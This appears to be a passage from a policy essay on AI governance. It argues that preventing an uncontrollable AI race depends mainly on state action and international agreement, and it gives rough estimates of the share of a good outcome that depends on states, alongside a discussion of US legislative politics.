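A more serious problem is that adding up the tasks treats them as substitutes. If two countries race to build a system that neither can control, excellent security in both won't make up for the lack of an agreement between them. When safety requires every task to succeed, failing at the one task that depends wholly on states means failing overall, however well companies do the rest. The state-dependent share of a good outcome would then be 100%. Adding up the tasks works better for dangers that people can reduce bit by bit, such as theft and ordinary misuse.

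### Need and supply

Higher stakes can therefore increase the need for state action without a matching increase in state action. Going from 0.25 to 0.32 means that the state has to become 28 percent more likely to do its part just to prevent a decline.

It is uncertain whether the United States will govern AI's risks. AI legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may not welcome one. President Trump has used the risk that China will catch up to argue for milder rules, as InfoCom notes. Amodei instead responds to the rivalry by calling for tighter export controls to preserve the American lead, so that American companies can be more careful.

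The kind of state action matters as well as the amount. In the original estimate, holding back and agreeing on limits across borders account for 0.35 of the 0.605 that depends on states, or 58%. A government that put all its effort into testing models and protecting them from spies could do a lot and still leave most of its part undone. Testing and security are also easier for a government that wants to win, because improving them need not slow its own developers much.
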